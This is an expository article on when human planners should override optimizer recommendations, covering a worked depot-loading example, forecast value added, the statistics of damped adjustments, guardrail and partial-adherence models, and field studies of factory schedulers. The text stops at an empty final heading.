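# Planners overriding optimizer recommendations in operational decision support

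## What planners override, and how an override is judged

Operational decision support is software that proposes routine decisions for a firm or a power grid, such as how much stock to order, which machine runs which job, which van visits which shop, or which power plant starts up next. An optimizer, the program that generates these proposals, looks for the cheapest or most profitable decision within limits set by its builders. The planner is the person who decides whether to follow the proposal, such as a scheduler, dispatcher, buyer, store manager or control room engineer. In most firms, the planner can change or reject the proposal before anyone carries it out, and doing either is called an override.

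Firms let planners override the software because managers may hold private information, meaning relevant facts that the software lacks, as Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) explain in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. At the car-parts retailer in that experiment, buyers rejected the software's choices more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). An override may correct a poor recommendation or spoil a good one, and it is hard to tell which. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) allows for both possibilities.

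### One evening at a depot

The example here is a small, imaginary depot that delivers juice and water to the shops of one town. Its numbers come from a factory problem worked through in Rajgopal's *Principles and Applications of Operations Research*, with the products and resources renamed and a demand forecast added.

Each evening, the planning system starts with data on past sales, stock counts, van sizes and the staff rota. A forecasting program uses the sales history to estimate tomorrow's demand, for example 500 crates of juice and 400 of water. The optimizer combines this forecast with the rest of the data to recommend how many crates of each to load. The planner approves or overrides the recommendation. Pickers and drivers then carry out the plan, and by the next evening the depot can measure the outcome in crates sold, hours worked and shops left short.

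People can intervene at almost any point in this chain. Before the optimizer runs, someone may correct a stock count, remove a broken van from the list or raise the forecast. Afterwards, the planner may change the recommended load, or reject it and reuse last Friday's. A driver may swap two stops during the route.

The optimizer itself has an objective (the quantity to maximise or minimise), constraints (the limits every plan must respect) and data (the numbers in both). The depot earns $10 on a crate of juice and $9 on a crate of water, so the objective is to maximise 10J + 9W, where J and W are the crates loaded. These are the constraints:

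| Limit | Used by a crate of juice | Used by a crate of water | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van space (slots) | 0.7 | 1 | 630 |
| Picking time (minutes) | 1 | 2/3 | 708 |
| Forklift time (minutes) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 135 |
| Juice demand (crates) | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| Water demand (crates) | 0 | 1 | 400 |

The best load is 500 crates of juice and 280 of water, for a profit of $7,520.

Now a shop owner calls to say that tomorrow is the street fair, and the planner expects the shops to want 600 crates of juice. She can make an input adjustment by changing the juice forecast from 500 to 600 and having the optimizer recompute the load. The new load is 540 crates of juice and 252 of water, worth $7,668 if she is right about the fair. Up to 540, each extra crate of juice brings in $10 and displaces 0.7 of a crate of water from the vans, which costs $6.30. The load stops short of 600 because picking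 time runs out at 540, and each further crate of juice would displace 1.5 crates of water, which would lose money.

She can instead make an output override and write 600 into the load itself. The rest of the plan then no longer fits, because 600 crates of juice and 280 of water need 700 slots. She has to take water off by hand, or fix the juice at 600 and have the optimizer solve again for the rest. The new solution has 162 crates of water and a profit of $7,458, $62 less than the load she rejected would have earned, even though her news about the fair was true.

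The comparison reverses if the pickers can stay 32 minutes longer, because 600 crates of juice and 210 of water then fit, and the day earns $7,890 before overtime pay. The depot has no data on whether the pickers would stay, but the planner may well know. This is unformalized knowledge, meaning what planners know about an operation that nobody has written into the model as data, a constraint or a cost. If the software has a field for it, she could enter the 32 minutes as a second input adjustment, and the optimizer would recommend the same load.

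Two field experiments at spare-parts retailers loosely fit the distinction between inputs and outputs. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that overriding outputs lowered profit. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found that merchants who adjusted the forecast fed to an inventory algorithm raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with automation without human intervention. The software and tasks may also have differed in other ways, so the difference in results can't safely be attributed entirely to whether merchants adjusted inputs or outputs.

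### Best for the problem as written

An optimizer's answer is best only in the sense that no other plan scores higher on the objective without breaking a constraint. Rajgopal stresses that a solution can be no more valid than the model is accurate. He describes analysts who realize from a nonsensical solution that they have left out an important constraint, then change the model and solve again. A depot has no analyst to call at six in the evening, so the planner accounts for the missing constraint by overriding the plan.

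A small gain in the objective can come with a large loss in something the objective omits. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, built a small example in which the optimizer maximises one quantity, x, and ignores another, y, that somebody cares about. The only optimal plan has x = 100 and y = 1, but giving up 1% of the objective, so that x = 99, allows y = 100. They chose the shape of the problem to make this point, so the example doesn't show how often such losses occur.

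Their power-grid example is closer to a real control room. On a network of three nodes, a standard simplified model returns a plan in which one generator supplies all 100 units at a cost of 5,000. A second generator could supply all of it at the same cost, so the solver's choice between them is arbitrary. In a fuller model of alternating current, the plan does not work, and the second generator has to run as well.

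Near-ties are common partly because the numbers in the model are uncertain. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) points out that a problem may have many plans that fall short of the optimum by much less than the uncertainty in the problem's definition. In the depot, 1% of the best profit after the forecast adjustment is $77, while a 5% error in the profit on a crate of water changes the total by $113.

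In *Organizational, Systems and Human Issues in Production Planning, Scheduling and Control*, MacCarthy (2006) doubted that anyone could specify every constraint when making a factory schedule. He also observed that making the schedule may be a small part of a scheduler's work compared with getting materials, people and machines in place to carry it out. Solvers have improved a great deal in the twenty years since, but both of the 2025 papers on power grids still recommend that a person or a regulator choose among near-best plans using criteria the model leaves out.

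Planners are not always right to override a recommendation. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews a study by Sun and colleagues of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. Workers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than recommended, because the algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress. Other workers switched to larger boxes, and Sun and colleagues suspected that they did so to save themselves effort at the firm's expense.

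### The plan nobody carried out

Adherence, the share of recommendations that planners carry out unchanged, is the easiest aspect of overrides to measure. During Zara's clearance sales, the retailer's software forecasts demand each week, computes the prices that maximise revenue and shows them to a manager responsible for one country. If the manager overrules a price, the software recomputes the expected revenue. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that adherence in the winter 2010 campaign was 61.0% in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries.

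Adherence is a poor guide to influence, though. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca note that a manager who accepts a recommended price may have had that price in mind already. Adherence also doesn't measure the size of the changes. In the web appendix to their 2025 experiment, Kesavan and colleagues report overrides on about 80% of established SKUs (stock keeping units, the individual products an inventory system tracks), but the average change was only 13 to 17%.

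Higher adherence need not mean better results either. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet write it as a number θ between 0 and 1, and model what people do in practice as a mixture:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × planner's existing policy

Most optimizers compute their recommendations as if planners will always follow them. When planners follow only some, the resulting policy is a mixture of the optimizer's policy and the planners' own. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct cases in which this mixture does worse than either policy alone, and others in which it does better.

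Judging an override requires the algorithm-only baseline, the result that would have followed if people had carried out the recommendation unchanged. The value of the override is the actual result minus that baseline. In most settings, the baseline has to be estimated because nobody observes it. When a planner overrides a van-loading plan, for example, the vans leave with her load instead of the optimizer's.

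This problem mostly doesn't arise with forecasts. Suppose the software forecasts demand of 500 crates of juice, the planner raises the forecast to 600, and the shops want 570. The software was off by 70 and the planner by 30, so her adjustment cut the error by 40 crates. This reduction in error is the forecast value added (FVA), which the textbook chapter *Human judgment* recommends that firms track. Had demand been 540, the errors would have been 40 and 60, and FVA would have been −20. The firm can score both forecasts against the same day's demand because changing the forecast does not change what the shops want. The average FVA over many days shows whether the planner's knowledge outweighs the noise she adds.

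The depot has to record what shops ordered as well as what it delivered, because with 540 crates on the vans it can deliver no more than 540, whatever the demand. A more accurate forecast may also leave profit unchanged. In the depot, juice forecasts of 560 and 700 lead to the same load. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele measured both accuracy and profit in their experiment and confirmed that gains in one do not necessarily bring gains in the other.

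Route overrides are hard to judge because nobody observes how long the recommended route would have taken. Suppose the optimizer sends a van clockwise round the town and predicts that it will be back at 2:15, but the planner sends it anticlockwise and it returns at 2:40. The override may not have lost 25 minutes, because the model did not account for a street fair that day and the clockwise route might also have run late. An analyst could run the clockwise route through the model again with the day's actual traffic, but only if someone measured traffic on the streets the van avoided. Comparing with days when the planner followed the software is easier, but planners presumably override most on unusual days, so the two sets of days differ in more than the choice of route.

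An override of a factory schedule is harder to judge because moving one job also shifts the jobs behind it and the people and materials waiting for them. For prices, Zara's recomputed revenue figure does not establish whether the manager's price was better than the software's, because it compares the two using the same model the manager chose not to follow.

Planners have the same trouble learning from their own overrides. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a supervisor who finds out whether a machine was right only after deciding to act, just as a doctor gets a biopsy result only by performing the biopsy. Under some conditions, the supervisor never learns whether the machine is better and never stops regularly overruling it. This happens in the mathematical model even without stubbornness or vanity, which suggests that persistent overrides don't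 always come from distrust of computers.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached the missing baseline in several ways, which can establish different things. Theory derives, from stated assumptions, the conditions under which an override can improve results or a planner can fail to learn, but it does not show how often those conditions hold. Researchers who sit with planners and watch them work can uncover knowledge and routines that no database holds. MacCarthy describes such fieldwork by McKay and colleagues (1995) in a circuit-board plant, where the actual scheduling procedure differed from the formal one.

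Company records can show how often planners override recommendations, by how much and in which circumstances. For forecasts, they can also show whether the overrides improved accuracy. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) uses such records to study planners' changes to AI-generated demand forecasts.

A field experiment can show what overrides cause because the firm lets them stand in some places and carries out the software's choice in others, so the results of both can be observed. The car-parts retailer did this across its stores. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where managers can override the prices that algorithms set.

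In a laboratory experiment, the researcher controls what participants know and what the software shows them. This makes it possible to isolate why people depart from advice, but it leaves out most of what a working planner knows about the operation. Some projects use both experimental and operational data. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments, combined with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer, that examine whether managers adjust forecasts differently when they come from AI.

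Researchers can test a new method on past decisions to see whether it would have reproduced or anticipated the planners' changes, but they can only estimate the results of plans that nobody executed. Case reports can show that a way of working is feasible in at least one firm, but they are weak evidence of cause. Rajgopal recounts one from the semiconductor maker Harris, which estimated that a new planning system had raised on-time deliveries from 75% to 95% and helped turn a $75 million loss into a $40 million annual profit. These figures compare Harris before and after the new system, so they don't separate the system's effect from that of other changes over the same period.

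## The theory of when an override can help

Long before planning software was common, psychologists argued over whether experts should overrule a formula. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared expert judgment with formulas for predicting how people would behave. Some of his colleagues objected to formulas on principle, on the grounds that every person is unique. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so.

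Meehl favoured formulas, but he described a case in which anyone would abandon one. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data. A broken leg is also easy to verify, and it makes it almost certain that he will stay home.

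Experts do much worse when they rely on general impressions. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, describes his early conclusion that the evidence strongly favoured statistics. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface Meehl added in 1996, which cites a survey of 136 studies, at most 5% of which favoured the clinician's informal prediction. These studies compared judgment with a formula, but a planner starts from the software's answer and decides whether to correct it.

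The street fair in the depot example is a broken leg, meaning a rare fact that the planning software lacks. Planners who override half of all recommendations can't be responding only to broken legs. Their overrides may still be right, because the software can also lack ordinary facts, such as next week's promotion.

### Sound on average, erratic from day to day

In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), Edward Bowman theorized that managers decide well on average but vary too much from one decision to the next. He proposed improving their decisions with simple rules. Such a rule might set next month's output at some fraction of forecast sales, less some fraction of the stock in hand. An ordinary optimizer would derive those fractions from costs, but Bowman estimated them from the managers' own past decisions. He tried the idea on half a dozen cases, mostly in production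 and employment scheduling.

Suppose the depot's planner adds 60, 140, 80 and 120 crates for four street fairs, an average of 100. If every fair adds 100 crates to demand, a fixed rule of adding 100 is more accurate than she is each time. If the fairs differ in size and she knows which are the big ones, the fixed rule makes no use of that knowledge.

Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, compared managers' production decisions at one electronics firm with a rule based on their average behaviour. The rule did considerably better than the managers' initial plans, which they made knowing little about future sales. When they revised those plans, they had reliable information about sales of specific items and did clearly better than the rule. Remus (1978), in *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment*,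 later found that such rules fitted players' decisions well in a business game, and that players of different rank differed in how erratic and biased they were.

Bowman's approach replaces the manager's decisions with a smoothed version of them. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, instead averaged the manager's forecast with a statistical model's. In all five business forecasting situations they studied, a combination of model and manager did better than either alone. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better of the two. They also assessed a simple rule that gives the model and the manager 50% weight each.

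Equal weighting works because separate mistakes partly cancel. If the model's errors and the manager's each have a variance of 100 and are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of 50. Averaging would still beat the model alone as long as the manager's error variance was below 300. The benefit shrinks if their errors are similar, which may well happen when the manager sees the model's forecast before making her own.

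### How much a planner has to know

Averaging the software's forecast with the planner's amounts to applying half of her override. If the software forecasts 500 crates and the planner forecasts 600, the average is 550. Whether she should apply all of her change, half of it or none depends on how closely her changes track the software's errors.

Kesavan and colleagues derive the condition in the web appendix to their 2025 experiment. Let e be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let h be the amount the planner adds. The adjusted forecast has an error of e + h, and the variance of that error is

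var(e + h) = var(e) + var(h) + 2cov(e, h)

The covariance, cov(e, h), measures how e and h move together. A well-informed planner adds crates when the software's forecast is too low and removes them when it is too high, so her covariance is negative. Her adjustments change the variance by var(h) + 2cov(e, h), and they reduce it only if

cov(e, h) < −½ var(h)

Suppose the depot has two planners, Ana and Ben. The software's error has a variance of 100, so a typical error is 10 crates. Ana's and Ben's adjustments each have a variance of 36, so a typical adjustment is 6 crates. Each planner's adjustments therefore help only if their covariance with the software's error is below −18.

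Ana's covariance is −10. Her adjusted forecasts have an error variance of 100 + 36 − 20 = 116, which is worse than the software's 100, even though she knows something and her changes tend to go in the right direction. Ben's covariance is −30, and his error variance is 100 + 36 − 60 = 76.

Equivalently, the correlation between e and h must be below −½ × sd(h)/sd(e), where sd is the standard deviation. For Ana and Ben, the threshold is −0.3. For a planner whose changes are typically 2 crates, it is only −0.1. At 20 crates it reaches −1, the lowest possible correlation, so adjustments that vary twice as much as the software's errors cannot reduce the variance, whatever the planner knows. The merchants in the 2025 experiment met the condition: their covariance was about −2,065, below the covariance threshold of about −1,181.

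#### Correcting a constant bias

Variance leaves out bias, meaning an error that persists on average. The mean squared error includes both:

mean squared error = (average of e + average of h)² + var(e + h)

If the software's forecasts are 5 crates too low on average, their mean squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. Anyone with a record of past errors can reduce this to 100 by adding 5 crates to each day's forecast, even without private information. Researchers have tried the same kind of correction on planners' adjusted forecasts in company data.

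If Ana's changes also average +5, her mean squared error is 116. Her FVA looks positive on this measure, although a flat correction would have done better. For this reason, Kesavan and colleagues warn against attributing accuracy gains entirely to managers' knowledge.

#### Applying part of an override

Damping means applying only a fraction k of each adjustment. The error variance then becomes var(e) + k²var(h) + 2k·cov(e, h), which is lowest when

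k = −cov(e, h) / var(h)

For Ana, k is 10/36, or about 28%, and her error variance falls from 116 to about 97. Damping rescues her forecasts because the noise she adds shrinks with the square of k, while the benefit of her knowledge shrinks only in proportion to k. Again ignoring bias, the results for both planners are as follows.

| Planner | No adjustment | Full adjustment | Half | Best fraction |
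|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (covariance −10) | 100 | 116 | 99 | 97 (at 28%) |
| Ben (covariance −30) | 100 | 76 | 79 | 75 (at 83%) |

Halving every adjustment reduces the benefit of Ben's changes very little and turns Ana's harmful changes into slightly useful ones. This makes 50% a reasonable choice for a firm that doesn't know which kind of planner it has.

A firm that keeps both the original forecasts and the adjustments can estimate k by regressing demand minus the software's forecast on h and taking the slope. This approach has at least two problems. Ana may start asking for larger changes once she learns that the firm cuts them to 28%. Applying a single fraction also shrinks a broken-leg adjustment as much as a hunch, so if she adds 100 crates for a street fair that is certain to happen, the depot loads only 28 of them. Separate fractions for different kinds of reasons would help if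 planners recorded their reasons honestly.

### When the more accurate order costs more

Variance and squared error give 10 crates too many the same weight as 10 too few, but the costs to a business often differ. Suppose each missing crate costs the depot $9, each surplus crate costs $1, and demand turns out to be 100. An order of 120 is 20 too many and costs $20, while an order of 90 is 10 too few and costs $90. A planner who changed the order from 120 to 90 would halve its distance from demand but raise the cost by $70.

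This is the newsvendor problem, in which someone has to order stock before knowing demand. With these costs, the best order is large enough to meet demand on 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of days. An optimizer given these costs therefore orders more than the forecast by design. A planner who mistakes this margin for a forecasting error and trims it will bring orders closer to demand on most days but lose money overall.

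The costs also determine how reliable a tip has to be. Suppose the depot plans to order 100 crates, which will match demand exactly unless a driver's tip is right. If he reports that demand will be 130, ordering 30 more saves $270 if he is right and costs $30 if he is wrong, so it lowers the expected cost whenever his chance of being right is above 10%. If he reports that demand will be 70, ordering 30 fewer saves $30 if he is right and costs $270 if he is wrong, so his chance of being right has to be above 90%.

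Rekik, Glock and Syntetos (2017), in *Enriching demand forecasts with managerial information to improve inventory replenishment decisions*, modelled a manager who receives a signal of this kind, which may be wrong and she may not trust. They found that adjusting orders helped even when nobody knew how likely the signal was to be correct. Their simulation used artificial data, so it doesn't measure how good real managers' signals are.

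They also proved that adjusting an order is equivalent to updating the estimated demand distribution and recalculating the order. For a single order quantity, an output override can therefore do everything an input adjustment can. But at the depot, writing 600 crates of juice into the load went wrong because juice and water share a van.

### A guardrail for a flawed algorithm

The variance condition gives no reason why a planner would know better than the software. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, examine several possible reasons. Their planner accepts every recommendation unless it crosses a limit that she has set. In their example, software recommends that a petrol station charge $5.10 a gallon. The manager thinks that $5.00 is the most she can charge, because the station around the corner charges $4.80, so she sets the price at $5.00.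 She would have accepted any recommendation below that. In symbols,

final decision = min(recommendation, planner's cap)

The model assumes that one decision is best and that moving further from it in either direction never reduces the loss. The planner doesn't have to know the best decision. Her cap is usually a rule of thumb that stays the same as data accumulate. A cap that is never below the best decision can't increase the loss, although a very high one never takes effect. If the cap is too low, it lowers recommendations that were right.

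Chen and colleagues find that the cap usually doesn't help if the algorithm keeps improving with more data. Suppose daily demand at the depot varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 20 crates, and the software estimates that average from past days. After 100 days, the estimate's mean squared error is 20²/100 = 4, so a cap 2 crates below the true average can't reduce the error. After 10,000 days, even a cap just 0.2 crates below the average can't reduce it, and few planners could set a limit that precisely.

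They then work through three situations in which more data does not cure the algorithm.

**Missing competitors.** Software that estimates demand from a station's own prices may ignore a rival's. Suppose the station sells 12 − 3p + r thousand gallons a day, where p is its price in dollars and r is the rival's. If the two prices have always moved together, the formulas in the paper give a recommended price of $3.00, the price the stations would charge if they colluded. When the rival charges $2.40, matching it raises daily revenue from $16,200 to $17,280. But matching earns less than charging $3.00 if the rival goes below $1.50, which could happen in a price war.

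In another example, demand falls along a curve, but the software fits a straight line to it. The planner looks only at which tested price earned the most, which was 5, and restricts the software to prices between the neighbouring test prices of 4 and 6. The best price is 4. However, the straight line that Chen and colleagues report gives a software price of about 5.05, which the planner's limits would not have changed because a range this wide corrects only large mistakes.

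If errors in a firm's records make 10% of past demand figures 50 crates too high, the forecast will be 5 crates too high however many records the firm collects. With a true average of 500, the software forecasts 505, and a planner can improve on that by capping the forecast anywhere between 495 and 505. The planner has this margin for error because the software's error never shrinks.

This model only partly fits real planners. It describes someone who approves most recommendations and stops the odd ones, but the merchants in the 2025 experiment made modest changes to most established products. The model also assumes there is a single best number. That suits prices and order quantities fairly well, but a factory schedule isn't a single number that a planner can cap.

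The three situations are also reasons to repair the software. The station could buy a feed of competitors' prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other models might fit the demand curve better and that statistical tests can find outliers. The guardrail limits the damage until someone notices the fault and repairs it, and a planner who keeps hitting her limit may be the first to notice.

### Advice that planners follow only in part

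Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume the opposite, that the optimizer's model is correct and planners depart from it. They ask what the optimizer should recommend if planners follow its recommendations only a fraction θ of the time, called the adherence level, and otherwise do what they did before.

Partial adherence matters most when today's decision affects tomorrow's. Suppose the optimizer recommends keeping little juice in the depot on Monday because it plans a large delivery on Tuesday. The planner follows Monday's recommendation, then orders her usual small delivery on Tuesday. The depot runs out, which would not have happened if she had followed either her own routine or the optimizer's plan on both days.

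Grand-Clément and Pauphilet built a small numerical example of this problem. The existing policy scores 0.50 and the recommended policy 0.55 if people always follow it. With partial adherence, the score is

0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

The result is 0.275 at 50% adherence and only 0.455 at 90%. The recommendation improves on existing practice only if adherence is above 95%. Such losses can provably be made arbitrarily large by choosing a bad enough problem, but the proof does not indicate how often they occur.

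A more ordinary example is deciding when to repair a machine that wears out. With full adherence, the best policy is to wait while the machine is in its four best conditions and repair it after that. If the planner's habit is never to repair, this standard advice can achieve up to 13.34% less than better-adapted advice, although there is no loss when adherence is at least 88%. If her habit is to repair the machine once it breaks down, the loss is at most 4.01%. The loss therefore depends on what the planner does when she overrides the advice, as well as how often she overrides it.

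Their remedy is to give the optimizer θ and the planner's existing policy, and have it choose the recommendations that lead to the best mixture. At the depot, it would recommend more stock on Monday because Tuesday's large delivery may never be ordered. Under their assumptions, such recommendations never do worse than existing practice. If nobody knows θ exactly, the optimizer can plan for the lowest plausible value. When decisions are independent, the best recommendations are the same at every level of adherence.

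The assumption that the model is correct is the hardest to accept, because missing information is a main reason to let planners override. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that if the recommended policy is already optimal for the true problem, mixing in the planner's policy cannot improve it. Their result that more adherence always helps, once the advice allows for partial adherence, depends on the same assumption. It therefore gives a firm no reason to press planners to comply when the optimizer lacks relevant information, such as the date of a street fair.

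The basic model also uses one adherence level for every situation and assumes the planner returns to a fixed routine whenever she departs from the advice. But a planner who hears about the fair overrides because today is unusual, and she picks a number that appears in neither her routine nor the optimizer's plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the model so that adherence can vary with the situation and the recommended action, which is closer to practice. Adherence is still hard to estimate, because when the recommendation matches the planner's habit, the records don't show which she followed. Her trust in the software may also change as she gains experience with it.

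Alibaba's warehouses offer a partial test of designing advice around the people who receive it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe how Sun and colleagues (2022) changed the recommended box size for orders where workers had more than a 50% chance of overruling it. The change cut non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. One order's box has little effect on the next, so the basic model gives no reason to change the advice. The improvement probably came from something missing from that model, such as workers accepting some boxes more readily than others, or the original software not accounting for items that fold.

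## Field studies of schedulers at work

Theory can establish how much a planner has to know before her overrides help, but not what planners actually know. Researchers studied this by watching and questioning schedulers in factories. Schedulers are the planners who decide which job runs on which machine and when.

### Making the schedule happen

In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988), McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott drew on a preliminary field study of job shops, factories where different orders take different routes through the machines. They argued that scheduling theory applies only where conditions are static enough to match its models. *‘Common sense’ realities of planning and scheduling in printed circuit board production* (1995), based on their fieldwork at a circuit-board plant, describes the rules of thumb that schedulers used to cope with an unstable factory. MacCarthy adds that a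 scheduler there depended on a network of informants, and that factory politics required more than one version of the schedule. The instability also made the decisions hard to automate.

Wiers relied more on measurement. In 1996 he studied four schedulers at a truck manufacturer, recording the disturbances they faced, the actions they took and how production performed. The four behaved differently, and some were nervous decision makers. In 1997 he found, as in the circuit-board study, that schedulers don't take the factory as they find it. According to van der Krogt, Little and Simonis, who build scheduling software for industry, the schedulers in both studies tried to change their capacity, what shipped when and even how machines were set up (*Scheduling in the Real World*, 2009).

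*Investigating the Work of Industrial Schedulers through Field Study* (Crawford, MacCarthy and Wilson, 1999) reviewed earlier field studies, found that few explained their methods well enough for their findings to be compared, and set out better methods. Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy (2004) then studied individual schedulers in several industries. According to MacCarthy, they observed and interviewed people on site, went back over particular decisions with the schedulers and had them check the findings. In most cases a computer system had already generated the schedule, and the schedulers spent their time getting the factory to carry it out.

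Some of this work was what Jackson and colleagues call compensation, which means making up for a failing in the formal system, such as coping with a shortage when somebody hasn't placed an order on time. Schedulers did much of their work through personal contacts. They collected news from the shop floor and suppliers, checked it, passed it on, bargained and traded favours. Wiers, Larco and Fransoo later studied how schedulers use their time and identified two main roles, making decisions and relaying information. Because they relay information, schedulers will often hear of a problem before anyone has entered it in the computer.

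In *Production Management and Ordinary Action*, Voß, Procter and colleagues (2001) studied the control room of a diesel-engine plant they call EngineCo, using interviews, video recordings and the shift logbook. Software ordered parts and started production almost automatically. It also drafted a schedule that made the best use of the expensive engine-testing equipment. Planners changed this draft before releasing it, because they knew the state of the plant and what was coming up.

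Boasson (2007), in *Human Aspects of Scheduling*, studied one scheduler, whom he calls Bob, at a chemical plant near Washington DC. He interviewed Bob by phone, then sat with him for seven hours one Wednesday while Bob built the next week's schedule and thought aloud. He returned the next day for four hours of questions.

### What an override can carry

The departures in these plants fall into six kinds, according to what the scheduler knew. One override can combine several of them.

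#### A constraint that the model lacks or misstates

Bob's employer, which Boasson calls FunChem, expected him to enter the week's demand and have the software generate a schedule. He built the schedule by hand instead and used the screen only to lay out the jobs. The software had no data on how many product changes a line could make in a day, when operators took their breaks or how much a truck could carry. Truck loads were fiddly to work out because the products were mostly water but differed slightly in weight. Bob therefore grouped orders into loads a truck could carry before scheduling anything. Because he never generated a schedule with the software, nobody knows how far it would have differed from his.

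Schedulers may not realise that they have left out a constraint. Van der Krogt and colleagues find that when they show users a prototype's first schedules, the users commonly point out errors caused by a constraint they forgot to mention.

A constraint in the model can also be too strict. EngineCo's software would not let work start on an engine if anything was missing, even a loose item such as the manual. The control room workers knew that nobody needed the manual until the engine shipped, and perhaps not even then in very urgent cases. They noted the problem in the shift book but could not override the rule in the software.

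#### Wrong or stale data

Workers at EngineCo routinely corrected the computer's records. When a box of parts arrived empty, a worker subtracted the 64 missing parts from the recorded inventory. Another worker found an engine in the storage area with loose screws and parts missing, although the system had recorded it as delivered to the customer long before.

On another day, the assembly line ran out of oil pipes. A colleague overheard a worker phoning round for them and told him that he had seen the boxes where Chris was working. Chris was using the pipes to convert some engines after an earlier problem, a job that the computer records probably didn't show. By then engines had moved on without their pipes, so the two men discussed whether fitters could add them at a later station.

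The workers also entered false data on purpose. When a storage tower lost contact with the control system, they could still move parts from the tower to the line, but the system no longer registered empty boxes and so stopped ordering more parts. The workers marked everything in the tower as faulty. The system then ordered replacements, which forklift trucks took to the line. This input adjustment worked because the workers knew how the software would respond to the false entries. It also misled a colleague in materials planning, who called to ask why so many parts were suddenly faulty.

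Overrides can damage the data that later decisions depend on. One of EngineCo's developers complained that drivers who give up on the automatic transport system and move a box by forklift don't always record where they put it.

#### An event known in advance

EngineCo originally released an engine for production only if every part was available. Then crankcases became scarce and customers more demanding, and the plant would have stood idle under this rule. Staff began to colour-code engines by the availability of their parts. Green engines had all their parts, orange ones were waiting for a part that was on its way, and red ones for a part with no delivery date.

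Anyone could check a green engine against the inventory. Accepting an orange one meant predicting that its part would arrive, and the control room workers took over responsibility for that prediction. They had to keep revising it, because even a green engine could turn red if someone found that a part was defective or missing.

#### A cost or preference absent from the objective

Bob deliberately left slack in the week's schedule. After a late order or a material shortage, he would have had to redo a tight schedule entirely, but with some slack he usually needed to change only a day or two. While Boasson was there, another plant asked for help because it had run out of packaging. Bob valued being able to help, and he also saw a social advantage in being free to choose whether to. FunChem's software assigned no value to the slack's benefits for the firm or for Bob.

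At EngineCo, the workers left a note to schedule one order as soon as crankcases arrived, because a customer needed it urgently. They also avoided running many troublesome engines in a row, which would have made it harder for the shop floor to meet its target for engines per hour. Whether avoiding these runs was good for the firm depends on how well the target served the firm. Store managers face a similar conflict when ordering software doesn't account for the work of handling stock.

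Preferences can also change after someone has written them down. Van der Krogt and colleagues worked with a maker of mobile network equipment that was moving from a production line to small teams. It could give each team one group of products, or use fewer teams that each switched between groups. The company wanted one group per team for the first few months, while people adjusted, and fewer teams after that, so an optimizer with either preference built in would have recommended the wrong arrangement for part of the year.

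#### A limit that someone can negotiate

Suppose a machine fills paint tins from 8:00. Each order takes two hours, and changing colour takes one. Customers want one white order by 10:00, a black order by 13:00 and another white order by 17:00. Only the sequence white, black, white meets all three deadlines, and it ends at 16:00 after two colour changes. The scheduler phones the customer who ordered the black paint and gets agreement to deliver it by 15:00 instead. She can now run both white orders first, change colour once and finish at 15:00.

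An optimizer that treats the 13:00 deadline as fixed cannot propose this sequence, but it will find it once the scheduler enters the new deadline. It could also help her decide whom to phone by relaxing each deadline in turn and listing the time saved. She would still have to know which customers are likely to agree and which did her the same favour last week.

Real limits are often flexible. *Production Scheduling Theory* (2000), which draws on consulting experience in Australasia, reports that capacity is seldom fixed because managers often negotiate for enough of it to make scheduling fairly easy. Bob considered the numbers of shifts and product changes open to discussion during the week. Van der Krogt and colleagues advise developers to compare a new tool's schedules with the ones the factory already uses. If the existing schedules break a rule described as absolute, the rule is probably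 a strong preference.

#### Habit or bias

An override may not reflect any special knowledge, although this is hard to establish by observation. The four schedulers Wiers studied worked for the same truck manufacturer but made different decisions. Personal habit presumably explains some of the difference, but the schedulers may also have faced different problems. Bob said that other schedulers at FunChem picked jobs by chemical makeup, by popularity, or in a set order that they found comfortable and had worked before.

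Overrides made out of habit should be easier to detect where the software's model leaves out little. Fransoo and Wiers used this idea in *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*. They chose a setting where the model in the material requirements planning (MRP) system, which works out what a factory has to make or buy and when, represented reality adequately. They then compared the planners' decisions with the system's proposals. Missing constraints are unlikely to explain frequent departures from the proposals in such a setting, but habit isn't the only remaining explanation, because a planner might have found a wrong stock count.

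### What a firm could write down

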